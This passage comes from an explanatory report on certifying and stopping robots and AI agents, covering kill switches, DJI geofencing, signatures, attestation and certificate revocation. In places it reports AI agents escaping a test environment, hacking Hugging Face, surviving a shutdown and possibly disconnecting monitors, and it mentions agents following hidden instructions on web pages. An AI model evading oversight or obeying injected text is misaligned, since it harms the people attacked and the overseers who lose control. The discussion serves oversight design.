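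To make a difference, that body would have needed prompt access to OpenAI's internal alerts, the expertise to interpret them and the authority to forbid a restart. It would not have needed a remote switch, as long as OpenAI obeyed. A switch saves time when the certifier already knows which machine is dangerous and the operator cannot respond within minutes, perhaps because nobody is on duty on a Sunday night. Otherwise, the case for a switch depends on how willing the operator is to act.

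### Operators who will not stop

An operator loses money whenever its machines stand idle. If each of the 500 robots brings in $100 a day, the fleet earns $50,000 a day. Suppose the certifier withdraws the certificates, the city takes ten days to enforce the withdrawal, and there is an even chance that the city fines the operator afterward. An operator that ignores the withdrawal takes in $500,000 during those ten days. Leaving running costs aside, the fine would have to exceed $1 million to make obeying more profitable. A company that expects to go bankrupt may not fear any fine, and a foreign company with no local assets may never pay one.

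California's proposed shutdown power would apply when companies refuse to contain systems that have gone wrong, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

But an unwilling operator may hide a fault, and then the certifier would have no reason to use its switch. Surprise inspections and protection for employees who report problems would help more in that case. The Californian recommendations would extend this protection to contractors and former staff. A switch would help if the operator instead openly kept its machines running after losing certification, because the certifier would know exactly which machines should not be on the street.

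A stop command would help only if the robots could still receive it, however. The operator has the robots in its depot every night and could disconnect the receiver. A company that is prepared to break the law to keep its fleet running may well be prepared to do that. To prevent it, the maker would have to build robots that cannot move without a working receiver, and a law-abiding operator's robots would then also stop whenever a receiver failed.

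The certifier may also be unwilling to use its control. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. A certifier that relies on an operator's fees might find it even harder to halt the operator's business than to publish an unwelcome notice. As a remedy, the Californian panel suggested that state officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer choose their own.

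The law can also act faster than supporters of letting a certifier stop systems sometimes assume. Under the Californian proposal, a shutdown order would take effect immediately and a court would review it afterwards, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the system. An operator with assets to protect would probably obey, and it could also face lawsuits. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks in the same week the recommendations appeared.

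There is still a good argument for giving the certifier control when an operator would defy even a court order, though such an operator is also the most likely to tamper with the switch.

### Places where nobody checks a certificate

Withdrawing a certificate has an effect only if someone relies on it. A lift controller that checks certificates can keep out a robot that has lost its own, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not have to show a certificate to anyone, and a drone over open country passes no checkpoint. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, complaining of AI agents loose in computer networks that "nobody can see them or verify who built them". Supporters of control conclude that only direct access to the machine will work.

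An unseen software agent is as hard to stop as it is to check. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs in data centres, on laptops and on phones, and that somebody would have to find all of it before shutting it down. Even the owner of a model can struggle with this. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work on the family of models behind the attack by 23 July, but then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that if an agent escapes without its operator's knowledge, stopping it may require several broad shutdowns at once, and that broader shutdowns can do more collateral damage.

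A certifier would be unable to reach some copies of a model. Developers publish the weights of certain models, meaning the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers without a stop channel. Hugging Face ran one such model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines to analyse the records of the attack. It had first tried commercial services, but they refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. OpenAI, meanwhile, had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test, so those safeguards did not restrain the attacking agents. The filters belonged to AI companies and were not stop commands, but they show that a restriction imposed remotely can hinder the victim without restraining the attacker.

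An AI system might also interfere with the means of stopping it. OpenAI advises security teams to assume that models may try to attack the systems that control them. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, cited a person who said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. OpenAI told them their reporting contained inaccuracies but did not identify any.

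The argument is stronger for physical machines. A drone is one object in one place, usually still running its maker's software, so a command or a built-in limit can control it where no official can reach it. Makers have tried this kind of control.

### DJI's no-fly zones

In 2013 the Chinese drone maker DJI introduced geofencing, in which a drone compares its GPS position with a map of restricted areas. The drone warned its pilot near such an area and would not enter it (Fortune, 2015). The restrictions covered airports, power plants, emergency zones and the White House, according to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*.

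DJI was the manufacturer, not a certifier, and the lock worked without anyone sending a command. But whoever supplied the map could close an area to every drone that used it. In 2015 the start-up Airmap was working with DJI to add temporary restrictions, such as those over stadiums during sports events. A certifier that supplied such a map would have a control channel, even if it thought it was only publishing information.

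DJI replaced the locks in the United States with warnings on 13 January 2025, a year after it began making the same change in Europe. The pilot now sees an alert based on official Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) data and can dismiss it, according to Tom's Guide's *DJI will stop restricting its drones from flying over sensitive areas*. DJI (2025) explained that it had introduced the locks voluntarily, when consumer drones were new and there were few rules for them. It said that aviation authorities had since drawn up their own maps and that Remote ID, which lets them identify drones in flight, had made enforcement easier. DJI also cited the principle that the operator bears final responsibility.

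Critics thought this trusted pilots too much. Newsshooter's *DJI Drone Update Eliminates Geofencing, Allowing to Fly in Restricted Zones Unlawfully* objected that the update made unlawful flights easier, and The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) questioned whether some pilots could follow the rules. Both mentioned a DJI drone that had just collided with a firefighting aircraft during the Los Angeles wildfires. PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025) also described the timing as surprising, because DJI was facing a possible ban in the United States.

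The collision is weak evidence for the locks because it happened before DJI removed them. If anything, it shows that the locks did not keep every drone out, perhaps because maps take time to update after a new emergency begins.

A pilot who strays towards an airport by mistake gets an alert under either system. The lock makes a difference when a pilot sees the alert and flies on, so the harm from removing it depends on how many pilots do that. Comparing counts of incursions before and after January 2025 might give a rough estimate, but nobody appears to have published a comparison that isolates the effect of the change. It would have to account for growth in the number of drones, and for Remote ID, which may lead to more recorded incursions because authorities notice more of them.

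DJI's reasoning is strongest where an authority can find the pilot in time, or where the prospect of a fine deters the flight. A fine issued afterwards can't protect an aircraft that encounters a drone while approaching the runway, so a built-in lock still has a clear advantage in that case. However, this supports putting a fixed limit in the drone more than letting an outside body send it commands.

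### What a valid certificate can leave out

A certifier can examine a robot honestly, sign an accurate statement and still miss something that matters. *Reconstructive Authority Model* (Fernandez, 2026) describes this problem in signed evidence about a machine's state. S_r is everything in the present situation that bears on whether an action should go ahead, and S_p is the part the evidence covers. In any real system S_p is smaller than S_r, and the difference, δ, is everything relevant that the evidence leaves out.

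Suppose everything in S_p looks right, but something in δ makes the action dangerous. A checker that receives only S_p will approve the action, even though nobody has forged anything and the checker has worked perfectly. The proof is essentially that a check cannot depend on information it never receives.

In Fernandez's example, a program approves a $10,000 bank transfer when all the signs are good. Suspicious behaviour then appears in another session before the money moves, but every check still passes if the evidence doesn't cover other sessions. The robots' signed evidence might likewise cover their software version, brakes and batteries. If nobody thought to include the detection of glass, all 500 robots could pass their checks and still drive into a glass bus shelter.

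Someone in favour of control might take this as proof that certificates are not enough and that the certifier needs a way to intervene. But Fernandez draws the corollary that even a mechanism that never fails to stop a system when the evidence shows a problem will do nothing when the evidence shows none. A certifier that decides from telemetry whether to stop the robots will miss any problem the telemetry doesn't show. OpenAI's test environment had a similar gap, because its agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw. An honest certificate issued in June would have described the isolation measures correctly but omitted the flaw, and a stop mechanism relying on the same evidence would not have been triggered.

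Fernandez proposes a different default, under which a system must halt, or do less, whenever it lacks information it needs. He compared this rule with an ordinary checker in a simulation of 100,000 steps. When the evidence covered only a tenth of the relevant state, 42 percent of the actions the ordinary checker allowed were invalid. Even when the evidence covered all of it, 23 percent were invalid, because the checker treated unclear readings as safe. The new rule allowed no invalid actions in either case.

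That perfect score is largely due to how Fernandez set up the simulation. His rule tests four conditions, and he notes that these are exactly what determines whether an action is valid in the simulated world. In a real city, the rule would usefully halt a robot whose brake reading was missing, but it would not halt one with a hazard that nobody had listed. Fernandez acknowledges that the data are synthetic and that the rule has not yet been tested on working systems. He also expects real versions of it to halt some systems unnecessarily.

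The gaps in certificates therefore support giving a certifier the power to stop a machine only if the certifier has evidence that does not come from the machine or its operator. Residents' complaints, police reports and hospital records could reveal a problem with glass that did not show up in the telemetry. The certifier could then act on a danger that its certificate had not covered.

### When the case for control is strongest

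Control is most valuable when the harm is fast and irreversible. If a machine can kill someone within a minute of going wrong, a withdrawal notice or court order will come too late, and compensation can't undo the death. Control is less valuable when the harm is something like a broken bus shelter, which can be repaired at the operator's expense.

The operator must also be one that the certifier cannot trust to act. If the operator is competent and willing, the certifier can share what it knows and let the people who understand the machines stop them. This condition is hard to judge in advance, because an operator that later defies the withdrawal of its certificate may have looked reliable when it applied.

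Stopping a system must itself be safe, which can be a problem for software as well as for robots. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that if an AI model suddenly became unavailable, businesses that had built it into their work could face disruption overnight. Stopping one dangerous function is usually safer than stopping the whole system.

Finally, the certifier needs better information than the operator, which it will rarely have because the operator sees its own machines every day. It is especially unlikely to have it when the operator is dishonest, since the operator controls most of the data about its own fleet. The certifier is most likely to know more when it can draw on data from other fleets. If three operators use the same part and it fails in two of their fleets, the certifier may be the only one who knows that the third fleet is in danger.

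In the earlier comparison, these conditions increase the harm that each stop averts and the share of cases that only the certifier would catch, and they reduce the harm done by a wrongful stop. Drones that spray pesticide could meet all of them. Suppose a valve has stuck open in two operators' fleets. A third operator, which has already ignored one withdrawal, uses the same valve and is about to spray beside a reservoir. A command that closes a separate shut-off and leaves the flight controls alone would prevent lasting harm, and a false alarm would lose the operator an afternoon's work. Delivery robots fit the conditions less well, because their operator usually knows more about them than the certifier does, most of the damage they do can be repaired, and some of them will always be crossing a road when the command arrives.

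## Writing a certificate that can be checked without the certifier

A certificate protects people only if relying parties can check it. A lift controller can check a well-designed certificate using a public key it already holds and a short exchange of messages with the robot. If the controller had to contact the certifier every time a robot arrived, a failure at the certifier could hold up deliveries across the city, and the certifier would learn which buildings each robot visited.

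### Signing the certificate

A digital signature uses a pair of matching keys, which are very large numbers. The certifier keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a certificate, it first runs the text through a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short number called the hash. Changing a single character of the text produces a different hash. The certifier then combines the hash with its private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can test whether the signature matches the text.

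RSA, a common signature method, can be illustrated with unrealistically small numbers. Suppose the certificate's hash is 4, the public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. The certifier raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The lift controller raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If somebody edited the certificate so that its hash became 5, the remainder would no longer match the hash. A forger could work out this private key by noticing that 33 is 3 × 11, but real RSA keys typically use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time.

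A certificate for one of the 500 delivery robots might contain these fields:

| Field | Example | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| System identity | Robot 417 and its public key | Ties the certificate to one robot, which can prove that it holds the matching private key |
| Software | Hash of version 5.2 | Identifies exactly what the certifier tested |
| Requirements met | Pavement safety test, 2026 edition | Lets a relying party judge whether the test covered the risks it cares about |
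| Conditions of use | Pavements and goods lifts, up to 90 kg when loaded | Keeps people from relying on the certificate in situations that the certifier did not assess |
| Dates | 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027 | Limits how long anyone can rely on an old test |
| Issuer | The certifier's name and the key it used | Lets the controller find the right public key |
| Signature | A number calculated from all the other fields | Exposes forgeries and alterations |

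The signature has to cover every other field. If the certifier signed only the software hash, an operator could raise the weight limit without invalidating the signature.

### Six checks at the lift door

A careful certifier uses two pairs of keys. It keeps the private half of a root key in a vault and takes it out only to sign certificates for a working key, which signs the robots' certificates. The lift controller holds the root's public key as its trust anchor, and each robot carries both its own certificate and the one for the working key. When a robot arrives, the controller goes through six steps:

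1. Build the chain. The controller follows the issuer fields from the robot's certificate to the working key and from there to the root key. If the chain ends at a root key it doesn't hold, an unknown body may have issued the certificate, or the controller's own list of keys may be out of date.
2. Verify both signatures. This catches forgeries made without the certifier's private keys, as well as genuine certificates that somebody has altered.
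3. Check the dates on both certificates. This catches expired certificates, provided the controller has a clock it can trust. If it took the time from the robot, a dishonest operator could set the date back.
4. Challenge the robot. The controller sends a random number it has never used before. The robot signs it with its private key, and the controller checks the answer against the public key in the certificate. This catches a robot carrying a copy of another's certificate. It also catches an impostor replaying an answer recorded earlier, because the number is new each time.
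5. Compare the software. The robot also sends a signed measurement of the software it is running, and the controller compares this with the hash in the certificate. This catches untested updates and some malware.
6. Compare the conditions of use. If the lift's scale shows 110 kg and the limit is 90 kg, the controller refuses the robot. This often catches honest mistakes, such as a shop overloading a certified robot.

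None of these steps needs a network connection beyond the link between the robot and the lift. The fourth and fifth steps are the hardest to get right.

The challenge establishes that the robot's answer is recent. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a 2023 overview by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, compares this method with two others. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published it as RFC 9334. A sender can add a signed timestamp, but then both sides need trustworthy clocks. Alternatively, another machine can regularly send everyone a new label to include in their messages, so only that machine needs a clock. A random challenge suits a lift because the robot needs no clock and can easily exchange messages with the lift.

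A robot can put a fresh signature on an old measurement. It might measure its software on Monday, save the result and sign it in answer to a challenge on Wednesday. An impostor could also relay the challenge by radio to a genuine robot elsewhere and pass back its answer. A time limit makes relaying harder, but the controller has to give a genuine robot enough time to sign, and a fast relay may fit within that limit.

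The software comparison depends on what takes the measurement. A compromised operating system could simply report the expected hash, which is why Thomas and colleagues consider reliable attestation hopeless without support from hardware. Many computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small protected component that holds keys and keeps a running record. As the robot starts up, each program hashes the next one before handing over to it. The TPM combines each hash with the value it already holds:

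new value = hash(old value followed by the new program's hash)

The final value depends on every program in the sequence and on their order. The TPM signs it together with the controller's random number, so a single reply serves for steps 4 and 5, and the controller looks for the same final value in the certificate. (Nvidia's AI chips can produce signed evidence of a similar kind.)

An intruder who breaks in after the robot has started leaves that record unchanged. Thomas and colleagues therefore added tools that check important files when a program opens them and re-examine the core of the operating system while it runs. On their Linux test system, attestation reduced performance by only about 1.3 percent. But they had to exclude some difficult attacks from their analysis because their standard components could not handle them. A matching software measurement is good evidence that many kinds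 of intrusion have not occurred, but it does not rule out all of them.

### Letting another machine judge the evidence

Checking software measurements is demanding for a lift controller, especially if several makes of robot use the building and each produces evidence in its own format. The IETF's architecture allows another machine, the verifier, to check them instead. The robot, called the attester, produces evidence about itself. The verifier judges the evidence and signs a result, which the lift controller, called the relying party, uses to decide whether to open the doors.

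The verifier depends on outside information. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the robot's hardware can take measurements and sign them securely. A reference value provider supplies the hashes of acceptable software. The verifier's owner sets the rules that the verifier applies, and the relying party's owner sets the rules that the relying party applies. One organisation can fill several of these roles, so a certifier could run the verifier and supply the hashes of the software it has tested.

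Birkholz and colleagues describe two patterns for getting the verifier's result to the relying party. In the passport pattern, the robot sends its evidence to the verifier, perhaps before the day's work begins, and carries the signed result. In the background-check pattern, the robot gives its evidence to the lift controller, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for an answer, much as an employer might contact a job applicant's university.

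With a passport, the lift controller can be offline because it needs only the verifier's public key to check the result. The robot still has to reach the verifier from time to time, but it can keep trying all night if the connection fails. However, a result issued at 5 a.m. does not reflect an intrusion at noon. A background check gives a current judgement, but it fails if the lift controller can't reach the verifier, and it shows the verifier where each robot is.

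Birkholz and colleagues also allow the verifier and the relying party to share a machine. The lift controller fills both roles when it carries out all six checks itself, so it can get a current judgement without a network connection. As a compromise, a large building could run one verifier in the basement for all its lifts. The lifts could then use background checks even when the building had no internet connection, though somebody would have to keep that verifier's list of acceptable software up to date.

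The relying party can even be inside the machine being examined. One of the IETF document's examples is a watchdog, a protected timer that restarts a device unless the timer regularly receives fresh results showing that the device is healthy. It is meant to free devices from malware that blocks updates and holds them to ransom. But if the certifier supplied those results to the robots, it could restart all 500 by withholding them, which would give it a control channel, just as an expiry check that stops the motors would.

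### How passports do it

Countries that don't necessarily trust one another check each other's electronic passports offline in this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets the rules. According to its *Machine Readable Travel Documents* (2015), each issuing country has a single root authority that certifies the keys of document signers, which in turn sign the data on passport chips. The chip also carries the document signer's certificate, so a border post that already holds the issuing country's public key can check the signatures without contacting that country.

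According to ICAO's *System Requirements*, border systems must at least check the signature to confirm that the proper authority saved the data on the chip and that nobody has altered it. This check does not detect whether somebody has copied the data to another chip. To prevent that, the chip must also authenticate itself, a feature that is optional for issuing countries.

Border control can skip the challenge step because an officer or a camera compares the traveller's face with the photograph. A cloned chip is therefore useful mainly to a lookalike. But the 500 delivery robots all look the same, so without a challenge, one valid certificate could get any number of uncertified robots into the lift. Passports also have a fallback that an unattended lift lacks. Under ICAO's rules, a failed electronic check does not by itself make a passport invalid, because officers can examine the document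 in other ways.

The passport rules also show how to decide how long keys should last. A document signer should use a private key for no more than three months, which limits the number of passports in doubt if somebody steals it. But border posts need the matching public key until the last passport signed with it expires. The same reasoning applies to the root key:

public key's life = time the private key is in use + longest life of anything it signs

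With ten-year passports, a document signer's public key has to last about ten and a quarter years. ICAO recommends replacing the root key every three to five years, so a root public key has to last roughly 13 to 15 years. A country that replaces its root key every three years will usually have four or five valid at once, and border posts must hold them all.

The robots' certificates last only a year, so the key lifetimes are easier to manage. If the certifier changes its working key every three months and its root key every three years, a working public key must last 15 months and a root public key four years and three months. If the certifier renews certificates evenly through the year, a thief who steals one working key puts about 125 of the 500 certificates in doubt. If the certifier had used the same key all year, all 500 would be in doubt.

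Long-lived documents also delay technical improvements. Countries are replacing Basic Access Control, an older method of controlling access to passport chips. According to Identity Week's *Deprecation of Basic Access Control (BAC)*, they must stop issuing passports with it from 1 January 2028, but have until 1 January 2038 to get existing ones out of circulation. A robot certifier that found a weakness in its signature method could replace every certificate within a year, provided the lift controllers could accept the new method.

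People outside government can use the same chain of keys. Biometric Update's *ICAO publishes master list of digital certificates for biometric passport authentication* reported in 2020 that ICAO was making its collection of country certificates available to them for non-commercial use. A charity could use the collection to check a passport chip without the issuing country knowing. If a robot certifier published its keys in the same way, any shop or building owner could check its certificates without registering first.

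### Installing, replacing and removing trust anchors

All six checks depend on the lift controller having the right key. Under ICAO's rules, a country can send its first public key by diplomatic courier or email, or put it on a website, but the receiving country must confirm through a separate channel, such as a phone call, that the key is genuine before trusting it. Otherwise, an attacker who tampered with the website could get border posts to accept passports signed with the attacker's own key. The installer of a lift controller could likewise phone the certifier to check that the key's hash matches.

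The controller also has to protect the key afterwards, because anyone who can add a trust anchor can get any robot through the doors. Birkholz and colleagues explain that the controller can also store limits on what the key's holder can vouch for. With such a limit, the controller would reject a maintenance engineer's pass signed with the robot certifier's key.

Planned replacement of a root key is fairly simple. The country gives 90 days' notice and then issues a link certificate, which uses the old key to sign the new one. Border posts that trust the old key can verify the link certificate without another phone call. The country should wait two days before using the new key, although ICAO acknowledges that remote, poorly connected border posts may need longer to receive it. A robot certifier could have the robots deliver the link certificate. Even a lift controller that had never been online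 could then use the old key to check and accept it.

Link certificates are no help if someone steals the root's private key, because the thief can issue them too. Under the passport rules, revoking an old root key also revokes any new key that it introduced through a link certificate. The country then has to create a new root key, distribute it and have every receiving country confirm it again through a separate channel. ICAO describes revoking a root certificate as "both extreme and difficult".

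The country may sign the announcement of the theft with the stolen key, since border posts may have no other key to check it with. They accept that one message and then stop trusting the key. A thief has little reason to send a false announcement, because it would make the stolen key useless. A false announcement would still cause major disruption, since all the passports that depended on the key would fail the electronic check.

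Replacing a stolen root key could be slow for a robot certifier. If 2,000 lift controllers held the public key and technicians could visit 20 a day, replacing it by hand would take 100 working days. The certifier could avoid most of those visits by installing two trust anchors from the start and keeping the second private key unused in a different vault. If a thief took the first private key, the certifier could use the second to sign an instruction for the controllers to delete the first trust anchor. The second key gives thieves another target, and an offline controller would keep accepting forged certificates until it received the instruction.

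### Certificates for AI agents

A robot can keep the same body and software for months, but an AI agent may run on a new model this week, follow different instructions next week and gain access to a payment system the week after. These changes make it harder to define what an agent's certificate covers and to decide when a change should void it.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, such as one chat session, because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently. An ID can carry safety certificates and a record of past incidents. Before relying on an ID, the recipient needs to know that nobody altered it in transit, that the supposed author wrote it, that it belongs to the instance in question and that the author is trustworthy. Signatures can verify the first two. For the third, Chan and colleagues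 suggest binding the ID to each of the agent's outputs, because an attacker could otherwise attach a genuine ID to another agent. Changing the underlying model or training it further would require a new system identifier.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a certificate that states how independently an agent may act. It defines five levels by the user's role, from an operator who makes the decisions to an observer who can only watch and use an emergency off-switch. A developer would give an outside body a test version of the agent and an evidence-backed argument that it stays at or below a given level. The outside body would run its own tests before issuing a certificate. The certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and operating environment. Giving the agent a tool that can alter a database, or moving it from a document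 editor to a shared whiteboard, could invalidate the certificate. The developer would then have to apply again, although the review could be faster for a minor change.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes the most detailed design, a Trust Certificate for agents in regulated industries such as banking. The certificate records what the agent may do, which tests it took, the results, the verdict and the date. Its signature ties this record to the exact code, the model version and the version of the ontology, a structured description of the industry's concepts and rules from which the tests derive. If any of the three changes, the certificate is void. An agent that passes at least 95 percent of its tests is approved, one that passes between 80 and 95 percent needs human review, and a software gate blocks the deployment of any agent that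 scores lower.

Tuan and Sanyal present these properties as design requirements, which their pilot did not test. The pilot did test four methods of generating the tests. The best covered only 48.3 percent of the applicable regulations on average, well short of the required 95 percent. The listed contents also don't include an independent issuer. If a company issued a Trust Certificate for its own agent, the certificate would be a declaration under ISO/IEC's definitions, even if its signature were valid.

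Voiding the certificate after any change is the easiest rule to check, because the relying party only has to compare hashes. But if an operator edits its agent's prompt once a week and the certifier takes two days to approve each edit, the operator must either run the agent without a valid certificate for two days a week or delay every edit, including urgent security fixes, by two days. A certifier could reduce the delay by approving several versions in advance and listing all their hashes. The IETF's architecture allows this, since a verifier can check whether a measurement belongs to an approved set.

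Another option is to certify a smaller part of the system that rarely changes. Suppose that a separate program refuses any payment above $500, whatever the agent requests. The certifier could test that program and sign its hash, and the operator could then change the agent's prompt every day without voiding the certificate. The certificate would cover only the payment limit, so the agent could still give bad financial advice. Thomas and colleagues similarly recommend, for attestation in general, designing the system so that the property in question depends on a few parts that a checker can measure.

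Even strict binding has gaps. A company that uses another firm's model over the internet usually cannot hash the model, so its certificate can only record the supplier's version name. An agent can also read a web page containing hidden instructions and start following them, even though its code, model and original prompt have not changed. Chan and colleagues describe how a trusted third party could check the agent's interaction history for such attacks while the agent runs, and add a certificate to its ID. But that party would see the whole history, including any private information, and the relying party would have to wait for the check.

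### When a valid signature misleads

A valid signature shows that somebody used a particular private key to sign a particular text, but not that the text is true. If an applicant deceives a passport office with a false birth certificate, the office may issue a passport that passes every electronic check at the border. Similarly, a robot certifier that skipped the braking test could still issue a certificate with a valid signature. Documents can also become inaccurate when nobody updates them. As of April 2024, according to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had released new versions of its GPT-4 model but had not revised the system card, the document describing it. A signature on that card would still have been valid.

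A signature also doesn't show who used the key, as the break-in at DigiNotar made clear. A thief with the robot certifier's working key could get a robot through all six checks by filling in its certificate carefully.

The evidence can also have the gaps that Fernandez described. For example, a cracked camera lens or a worn brake does not change the hash of version 5.2.

Finally, the certifier may have withdrawn the certificate. The robot's copy would still have a valid signature and an expiry date in the future, so the six checks alone would not detect the withdrawal.

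## Setting expiry dates and announcing withdrawals

Suppose robot 417's certificate runs until the end of September, but the certifier withdraws it in March. A lift controller that last received an update from the certifier in February could keep admitting the robot until the certificate expires. The certifier can prevent this by sending out notice of the withdrawal or by issuing certificates that expire sooner. Either way, some machine has to get new statements from the certifier far more often than once a year.

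### Five ways to pass on a withdrawal

The certifier can publish a signed list of withdrawn certificates, which web engineers call a certificate revocation list. The lift controller downloads the list and checks each arriving robot against it. *Shaping a Quantum-Resistant Future* (2026) points out that the information in such a list can be days old. Because the signature protects the contents, anyone can deliver the list. A lift with no internet connection could even get it from a visiting robot, as long as the controller kept the newest copy it had seen. A robot whose certificate had been withdrawn might bring an old list, but the next certified robot would bring a newer one.

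Alternatively, the controller can ask the certifier about a single certificate when a robot arrives. The web's system for these queries, the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". According to *zk-X509* (2026), an answer takes about 1 kilobyte, whereas a list can take 100 kilobytes to 1 megabyte and typically comes out only every 24 to 72 hours. But a live answer can also be old, because the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules that web certifiers and browser makers have agreed on, let a certifier reuse a signed answer for up to four days.

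The robot could also fetch the answer in advance and carry it as a status proof, as web servers do in a practice called stapling. The controller then needs no connection, and the certifier doesn't learn which building is checking. But a robot whose certificate has been withdrawn could leave out the proof, so the controller has to turn away any robot that arrives without a recent proof.

A compact status list holds the same information in less space. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) describes one for mobile-phone networks. The certifier numbers certificates in the order it issues them, and every relying party holds a list of withdrawn ranges, which it can check without a network connection. If the delivery fleet's certificates were numbers 1,200 to 1,699, one range would cover all 500 robots. A list could instead store one bit per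 certificate, 0 for valid and 1 for withdrawn, which would take 63 bytes for the whole fleet, excluding the signature.

Finally, the certifier can issue certificates that last only a few days or hours. To withdraw one, it stops renewing it and waits.

| Method | How long a withdrawn certificate can still work | Work involved | What the certifier can observe | Who needs a connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
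| Published list | Until the list is too old to accept | Every relying party downloads the whole list | Who downloads the list | Relying party, from time to time |
| Live query | Until the certifier's answer is too old to accept | One small answer for each check | Each use of each certificate | Relying party, at every check |
| Status proof carried by the system | Until the proof is too old to accept | One proof per system per period | When each system fetches a proof | System, from time to time |
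| Compact status list | Until the list is too old to accept | As for a published list, but with smaller downloads | Who downloads the list | Relying party, from time to time |
| Short-lived certificate | Until it expires | One new certificate per system per period | When each system renews | System, from time to time |

The amount of work depends on the size of the scheme. If 2,000 lift controllers each download a list every hour, they make 48,000 downloads a day. If the 500 robots each take 20 lift rides a day, live queries would require only 10,000 answers a day. However, anyone can host copies of a signed list, and a small scheme's list would be tiny. *Fine-grained CDN Delegation* (2025) makes a similar point about website owners who let another company serve their pages. An owner who issues few certificates has a short withdrawal list, but an owner who answers live queries instead needs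 a server that almost never fails.

### Choosing a freshness limit

The building's owner sets the freshness limit, which is the maximum age of a list the controller will accept. Let A be this limit and P the time between lists, both in hours. A has to be at least P, or the controller would reject its newest list before the next one came out.

Suppose the certifier publishes a list at noon and withdraws robot 417's certificate a minute later. The noon list does not include the withdrawal. If the controller's connection fails before the next list arrives, the controller will keep using the noon list until it is A hours old. It will therefore admit the robot for almost A hours after the withdrawal, unless the certificate expires first.

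The freshness limit also determines how long the controller can work without a connection. If it has fetched every list so far, its newest one is never more than P hours old. In the worst case the connection fails just before a new list appears, when the old one is already P hours old and has A − P hours left. This gives two formulas:

longest exposure = A, or the time left until the certificate expires, whichever is shorter

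guaranteed offline use = A − P

With hourly lists and a limit of one day, P is 1 and A is 24. The lift might admit a withdrawn robot for up to 24 hours, and it can always serve certified robots through a 23-hour disconnection. Other settings give these results for a certificate with months left to run:

| Hours between lists (P) | Freshness limit in hours (A) | Longest exposure | Guaranteed offline use |
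|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 1 | 24 | 24 hours | 23 hours |
| 24 | 24 | 24 hours | None |
| 24 | 48 | 48 hours | 24 hours |

The exposure is always P hours longer than the guaranteed offline use, where P is the number of hours between lists. Publishing more often narrows the difference but can't remove the trade-off, so an owner who wants the lift to work through a 23-hour disconnection has to accept at least 23 hours of exposure. With daily lists and a one-day limit, the building has a day of exposure and no guaranteed offline use, so a download that arrives a minute late shuts out every robot.

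The 24-hour exposure is a worst case. While the connection works and the controller downloads each hourly list as soon as it is issued, a withdrawn robot can use the lift for at most an hour, and for half an hour on average. Somebody could jam the connection to keep using withdrawn robots, but only for up to a day if the controller refuses robots once its list is 24 hours old.

Short-lived certificates follow the same arithmetic, with the certificate's life in place of A and the time between renewals in place of P. If certificates last 24 hours and each robot renews every hour, a robot can use the lift for up to 24 hours after the certifier stops renewing its certificate, and a certified robot can always go 23 hours without renewing. The robot, rather than the lift, now needs the connection, which suits a lift in a basement. But the certifier has to sign 12,000 certificates a day for the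 fleet instead of 24 hourly lists. With either method, it needs its working key available day and night.

Clock errors change both results. If the controller's clock is ten minutes slow, a list that appears to be 24 hours old is really 24 hours and ten minutes old. If the clock is ten minutes fast, the guaranteed offline use shrinks to 22 hours and 50 minutes. For an error of up to e hours either way, the exposure can reach A + e, and the guaranteed offline use falls to A − P − e. A cheap quartz clock might drift ten minutes in a year, which hardly matters, but a controller that loses power and restarts with the wrong date could accept a list that is months old. As a partial remedy, the controller can store the publication time of its newest list and never let its clock show an earlier time.

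The certifier's own delay can matter much more than the freshness limit. Under the CA/Browser Forum's rules, a web certifier must revoke a certificate within 24 hours of obtaining evidence that somebody has stolen its private key. If it learns that someone has misused the certificate, or that the certificate contains inaccurate information, it should revoke it within 24 hours but has up to five days. If the robot certifier took five days to decide, a robot might keep using the lift for 144 hours after the first report, and only 24 of those hours would be due to the freshness limit. Cutting the limit from 24 hours to 12 would reduce the total by about 8 percent, but would more than halve the time the lift can work offline. Keeping the 24-hour limit and deciding in one day instead of five would reduce the total by two thirds.

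### Status checks on the web

Web certifiers, known as certificate authorities, vouch that the holder of a key controls a website's name. They don't vouch that the site is honest or safe, but they have had to withdraw certificates on a larger scale than any robot certifier is likely to face, and several of their methods have worked less well than they hoped.

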